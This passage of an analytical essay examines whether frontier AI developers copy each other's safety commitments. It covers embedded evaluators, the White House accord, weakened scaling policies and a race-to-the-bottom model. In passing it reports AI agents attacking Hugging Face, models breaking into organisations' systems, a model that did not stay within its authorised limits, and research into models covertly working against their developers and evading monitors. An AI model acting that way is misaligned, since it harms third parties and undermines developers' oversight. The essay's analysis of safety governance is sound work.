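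Under the commitment, evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman replied a few hours later. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the essay, but he wrote only "Dario is right" and did not commit xAI to anything.

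Altman's reply is better evidence of a peer effect than anything in the history of the frameworks. He openly answered a named rival the same day and took up an unusual detail of the rival's plan, employee-like access, which no summit text or law required.

Recent events had also given every AI developer reason to reassure the public that September. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several former employees of AI companies had gone public with warnings. Altman said that pacing AI development had been a major topic within OpenAI for weeks.

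OpenAI had also already worked with outside evaluators. After the attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated it on site, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and given METR access to their most capable internal models. So OpenAI might well have expanded its work with evaluators without prompting from Anthropic. The July attack can explain why OpenAI would announce something that autumn, but not why Altman adopted Amodei's particular remedy within hours.

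Learning is an unlikely motive, because nobody could have found out in an afternoon whether embedded evaluators work. Rivalry and the wish to look responsible are more plausible, and Amodei has described how rivalry might operate. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Anthropic has tried to hire thousands of people, and that when candidates accept because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

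If this is right, developers use safety commitments to compete for staff as well as customers, and copying should be strongest among companies that recruit the same people. But Amodei stands to gain from showing that his strategy works, and being "interested in" a practice is not the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who often criticizes the AI companies, adds that candidates may cite a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. A rival could then misjudge how much the practice matters to recruits and copy it on bad information, as the chemical company did in the emissions reports example.

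The companies may also want to appeal to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap, for *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, that safety credibility is what investors "are being asked to pay for". This motive explains Anthropic's pledge better than OpenAI's reply, because Altman said on the same day that it would be ill-advised for OpenAI to go public while concerns about safety were so acute.

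### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump presented. Under the accord, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

The accord provides almost no evidence of copying. The six companies signed it together at the government's invitation, so no signature came early enough to influence the others. A test of imitation needs one company to act first and a rival to respond, and only Altman's reply fits that order.

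The accord is also the weaker commitment. An auditor who visited for a week each year and read documents the company selected would arguably satisfy the quoted words, but nobody would describe that as employee-like access. The difference matters because OpenAI can now link any programme of outside evaluation to either commitment. When it announced its programme in November, it cited the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge, and takes this as a sign that it is retreating to the accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by contrast, cites both the accord and the pledge.

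The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the accord were the main cause, all six signatories should set up evaluations, each with as much access as it was comfortable giving. If Altman was matching Anthropic, OpenAI should offer something close to Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's programme gives more access than the accord's wording requires but less than Altman promised.

Commentators also disagree on how free OpenAI was to choose. Mowshowitz says no one was forcing the company to do anything. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that in the week of the announcement California sued the company over the loss of control of its systems. A voluntary accord with a president is hard to classify, because refusing to sign could also hurt a company.

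### What the two companies delivered

Anthropic again moved first. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In mid-October it gave a METR team access to its systems. OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September. These included time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

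The most detailed terms available are those of METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must join in before substantive talks with others who make contact |
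| Publishing | No prior approval needed | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| What the company can remove | Customer data, legally privileged information, some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |

The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

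On these terms, Apollo's staff don't have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers OpenAI approved in advance.

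The four assessments also vary a lot in independence. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. That may well make the models safer, but it resembles contract work more than an audit, as Mowshowitz observes.

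Apollo's assessment is useful despite the restrictions, because it breaks a broad safety claim into four that evidence could contradict. It will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, whether tough tests elicit this behaviour, whether models have tried it during use inside OpenAI, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something employees said, Apollo can report the refusal.

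That safeguard depends on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, they will probably not volunteer much to an assessor, whatever the reason for the firings.

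OpenAI's defence is that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had made the same point about missing standards two months earlier in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The defence is reasonable for a pilot, but a company that never intended to go further could say the same thing. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart, as they do when a company with a net-zero pledge is slow to act on it. The later phases will be more informative than the first.

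Anthropic's arrangements with outside evaluators deserve the same scrutiny. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. Accenture depends little on Anthropic for money, but it earns some of its income from helping businesses use AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

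Redactions can also weaken an honest evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the project began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. The project's terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. The embedded team's terms are much tighter, and its first reports will show how much difference that makes.

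The same assessment found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had just called for a slower pace, but the essay committed Anthropic to act alone only on the evaluators, and left slower development to coordination among companies and governments. Critics may still see the faster pace as a broken promise, because a general call for caution can sound like a commitment.

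So far, the promise made in September has spread more completely than the practice. Cao and colleagues found hints of a similar split in shareholder votes. Altman matched Amodei's promise within hours, but OpenAI took two months to sign contracts. Those contracts provide less than Altman promised, which is a claim gap. It would become safety-washing if OpenAI presented the narrower programme as employee-like access, but in November it described the access more modestly, as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

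### Why a dozen developers are too few for the usual tests

Most of the studies of corporate environmental claims drew on hundreds or thousands of companies. Only twelve AI developers have published a framework under the Seoul commitments, so there are only twelve first publications to study. Developers published the four frameworks of February 2025 in response to the same deadline, so those four count statistically as little more than one event.

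Nearly all the methods for separating imitation from shared causes also need companies with different peer groups. Frontier developers all watch one another, so each is in every other's peer group. If a researcher scored the twelve companies' safety claims and subtracted each year's average to remove the effect of summits and laws, regressing a company's score on its peers' average would give a slope of exactly −11, whatever the companies had done, just as it gave −4 for the five cement makers.

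The method based on shareholder votes doesn't transfer either, because chance played no part in the September pledge. Amodei chose what to pledge, and he chose to do it when the whole industry was under pressure. There is also no obvious comparison group of companies that are similar to frontier developers but don't compete with them.

Suppose a researcher predicts that OpenAI, as Anthropic's closest rival, will be the first to match its pledge, and it is. If the accord's five other signatories were equally likely to go first, the prediction had a 20% chance of coming true by luck. Economists usually want that chance to be below 5%, so the result would not be statistically significant even if the theory were right. If the same thing happened with three unrelated pledges, the chance would fall to 1 in 125, but OpenAI could still just be quick to announce things.

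With so few companies, researchers have to rely on dates, wording and testimony. The most valuable evidence would be internal documents, like UBS's report on its competitors' climate commitments. A memo in which a company discussed a rival's framework before writing its own would be more informative than any regression on twelve companies. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make such documents public, although it concerns the company's loss of control over its systems, not the origin of its commitments.

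## Does the race between AI developers weaken their safety claims?

Two leading AI developers have weakened their safety promises, and both give competition as a reason. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A weaker promise is easier to keep, so these changes may have brought the companies' claims closer to their conduct. The evidence on conduct is mixed, because both companies stopped some work in 2026 after accidents.

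### Race to the top or race to the bottom

Anthropic (2026) explained the "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies "to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards, when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had hoped that publishing the first version would encourage other companies to introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or inform laws.

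In a race to the bottom, competition weakens safeguards. Safeguards take time, staff and computing power, so a developer that spends less on them can release its models sooner. Its rivals then cut their own safeguards to keep up. Before Anthropic had a safety framework, its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that rapid progress could trigger competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

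In a race to the top, a developer would probably strengthen its safeguards after a rival does, and any clause about rivals in its policy would probably commit it to matching their stronger safeguards. In a race to the bottom, it would probably loosen its safeguards after a rival does, especially if the rival is close behind. Both could happen at once, since a developer might copy a rival's filter for dangerous questions, which takes little time or money, but refuse to match a six-month release delay.

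A developer that cuts a safeguard makes its claims less accurate, and so widens its claim gap, only if it leaves its old policy in place. If it rewrites the policy to admit the cut, the gap doesn't widen, but the public is exposed to the same danger.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of the race to the bottom, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

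A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With n teams, all of them settle on the same level:

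precautions = μ / (e × n), with a maximum of 1

Suppose there are five teams, the enmity is 1 and μ is 2. Precautions are then 2 / (1 × 5) = 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. All the teams would be better off with full precautions, but each has a reason to cut them. If one team lowers its precautions from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. Winning instead of a rival is worth 1 to it, so its expected gain is 0.005. It also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the one race in five that it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so every team makes the cut. As precautions fall, winning is worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At 0.4, the gain from another cut is 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002, which equals the loss, so the teams stop cutting.

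With only two teams, each wins half the time, so cutting precautions by 0.01 brings an expected loss of 0.005. This cancels the gain, so both teams keep full precautions. The table gives the risk of disaster for other cases, with μ still at 2.

| Number of teams | Risk with enmity 1 | Risk with enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

Surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these risks:

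| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is known, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of 0.3, because if it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. AI developers publish their results on the same tests, so their situation is probably closer to this case than to the one in which no team knows any team's capability.

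More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ, the relative importance of capability, at 5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

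### What the model leaves out

The teams in the model make no public claims, and nobody outside checks their precautions. Suppose all the teams in the first example announce full precautions. With two teams the announcements are true, but with five, each team's claim exceeds its actual precautions by 0.6. So if teams never revise their claims, more competitors widen the claim gap. If the five teams honestly announced precautions of 0.4, the gap would disappear, but the risk of disaster would still be 60%.

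The model also can't produce a race to the top, because more precautions never help a team win. Real developers have customers, employees and regulators who may reward them for being careful. A bank might prefer an AI model that leaks less data, and a researcher might choose an employer for its safety policy. The model therefore shows how a race to the bottom would work, but it isn't evidence that AI developers are in one.

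Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the teams in their model might agree to take more precautions than competition would lead them to. Each team would then gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others would need some way to verify that it hadn't, such as outside checking.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The full *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It can then lower its safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer"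 and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release would raise the overall risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. For example, if a rival's unprotected model would help anyone make a biological weapon, a strict filter on OpenAI's model would stop few attackers. The filter would still inconvenience honest biologists, who might switch to the rival.

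Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework focused partly on this clause. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, although a shorter review is not necessarily worse. OpenAI said that more frequent releases required automated tests that could keep up.

The conditions would prevent some of the worst results of a race. Suppose that three developers have safeguards worth 9, 8 and 4 out of 10. Under OpenAI's rule, the first two could go down only to just above 4. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams keep cutting safety a little further in response to each other. But under the rule, the least careful developer still sets the minimum, so if the third developer fell to 2, the other two could go down to just above 2.

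OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions have been met. A small reduction in safeguards at one company may not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but five companies could each reach that conclusion about their own reductions. Because OpenAI must announce a change, outsiders would at least know that it had used the clause. But under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers must also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. This routine comparison could influence a decision without any announcement.

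The framework has a stricter rule for the most dangerous models. If a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to this level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards. The timing of the revision looks suspicious, although the 2025 framework had said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became that capable. Whether the revision strengthened or loosened the rule depends on what the new version requires.

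### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute summarized this as meaning that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

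GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification for relaxing its promise. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore acted on what rivals might do, rather than in response to a particular rival cutting its safeguards.

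Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before laboratory trials finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

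Anthropic could have kept its pledge but defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, which would have been decoupling. Anthropic rejected this option as undermining the spirit of the policy. A company that openly lowers its promise is more honest than one that decouples, much like a greenwashing firm that stops advertising. But the public loses a standard for judging the company.

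### Was the old pledge ever unconditional?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that the change is smaller than it looks. It says earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones, but admits that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

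Commenters on the post disagreed about what the earlier promises meant. One quoted an older text on such commitments, which says that developers will delay "if needed", and argued that it would be strange to read that phrase as an exception for when rivals don't delay. But the same text warned that voluntary commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone.

A policy can be safety-washing without containing a false statement. If most people heard a firm pledge to pause, and the exception was in the policy's details, the old policy may have seemed stricter than it was. The new version would then have corrected that impression more than it changed the commitment.

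In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. The clarification changes little, because every company is free to pause, and a company that chooses not to has broken no commitment that outsiders could catch it breaking.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The new policy replaces the general pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. The table summarises these commitments, which come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly accelerate the company's own AI research.

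| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead |
| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

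The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic doesn't commit to delaying in that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table omits. If it goes ahead mainly because its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Its risk report must also compare its safeguards with competitors'.

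*Racing to the Precipice* also predicts the least caution in a close race. In its model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. Anthropic's firmest commitment to delay likewise lasts only as long as its lead. The commitments are therefore weakest in the situation that is most dangerous in the model, though this doesn't show that Anthropic will behave like a team in the model.

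In its clause, OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a careless rival, but not to catch up with a safer one. Anthropic's commitments cover that second case, since it promises to try to catch up with safer competitors, but it sets no minimum for a race with careless ones. A rule combining the two would be stronger than either company's.

### Which safeguards do rivals match?

Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months, but the chronology of the frameworks shows that summits and other shared causes could explain much of this. OpenAI's own text is better evidence that developers influence each other. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced "Capability Reports" and "Safeguards Reports" to document what a model can do and how well its protections work. OpenAI adopted reports with almost the same names six months later,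 and a footnote in its 2025 framework says that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". Another footnote says that Meta's framework helped inform OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI's framework also lets it loosen its safeguards in response to rivals.

The footnotes show that procedures spread, but reports demand less of a company than delays do. Filters are a more substantial case. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies have added similar filters. Anthropic stands to benefit from this account, but if it is accurate, a public promise changed the company's conduct and rivals adopted real safeguards too. Anthropic also says that the protections it activated in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost, which may be why similar ones spread.

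Some apparent matching is shallow. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that this echoed Anthropic's written "constitution" for its models. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the contrast with Anthropic had, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still relies on rules while Anthropic emphasises character. A measure that compared only headings would have counted the reorganisation as imitation.

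### Pauses after accidents in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, which developers in a race to the bottom should be reluctant to do. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the company halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment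 and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom. They are weaker evidence for a race to the top, because they followed the companies' own accidents, not a rival's better safeguards. A company might also pause to avoid lawsuits and new laws. And an agent that ignores its limits is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if no customer cared about catastrophic risk.

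Shelving a model is still more convincing than a pledge because it is expensive, like the overspending that deters imitators in *Greenwashing Under Competition*. A two-week pause costs much less, so it is weaker evidence of a company's commitment. The best test would be a long pause during which a rival released a clearly better model, because a company would have to choose between its safeguards and its competitive position only in that situation.

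OpenAI's later safeguards are more specific than most of its promises. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its protections for models during research, use inside the company and public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the company trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An assessor inside the company could test the 35-second claim by timing it, but nobody could test a promise of "robust safeguards" that way.

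Employees also pressed developers to slow down, in the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They can influence a developer even if its rivals do nothing, because it needs their skills and they can see whether its claims are true. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can be careful with its own model and still refuse to wait for others, so a developer considering a long pause can't count on all its rivals to join.

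### How far the environmental evidence applies

Research on environmental claims suggests that greenwashing depends on how much real improvement costs, how easily others can detect a false claim, and how many rivals a company has.

| Condition | Companies making environmental claims | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the real thing | Often high, but may fall with experience | Modest for filters, possibly prohibitive for the strongest security |
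| Chance of detection | Higher where public records exist or rivals are nearby | Higher for released models, low for training and internal use |
| Number of rivals | From one to hundreds | A few at the frontier |

The comparison between environmental claims and AI safety claims works best on cost. In Ille and Sanchez Carrera's evolutionary model, making real greening cheaper reduced greenwashing more than any other change of the same size. AI developers similarly seem to copy cheap safeguards and attach conditions to expensive ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, which is a lot for a company short of computing power but a much smaller burden than stopping. Unlike a cleaner kiln, which may become cheaper as companies learn to build it, a promise to keep AI models safe can become more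 expensive as the models become more capable.

Rivals can check only some of a developer's safeguards. They can test whether its public model refuses dangerous requests, much as cement makers in the same Chinese city can see whether a neighbour has installed a new filter. They can't see how well the developer protects its files or what its models do during training. Even the developer may not know whether its safety claim is true. An engineer can measure a kiln's emissions, but Anthropic couldn't determine whether its models had crossed the biological threshold it had set.

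Competitive pressure can be strong even among a few AI developers. Having few rivals does help, because a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than a hundred, and Anthropic's promise to match safer competitors requires evidence about only a few companies. But among New York's garages, the first nearby competitor had a much larger effect than an average one, so a single rival may create most of the pressure. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, even two teams face a 42% risk of disaster if they know each other's capabilities and strongly dislike losing.

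The comparison also fails because emissions add up. A cement maker that cuts its own emissions usually reduces the total even if its rivals do nothing, unless its customers move to dirtier producers. An AI developer's filter may achieve much less if attackers can use a rival's model instead. This makes the argument in OpenAI's clause more reasonable than a similar argument from a cement maker, but also easy to abuse.

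The other failure is that the public may not learn from scandals in time. In Ille and Sanchez Carrera's model, greenwashing limits itself because scandals make the public suspicious. The accidents of 2026 may have had the same effect, since they were serious enough to alarm the public and the developers could still recover from them. But a catastrophe of the kind safety frameworks are meant to prevent could itself be the first proof that a safety claim was false.
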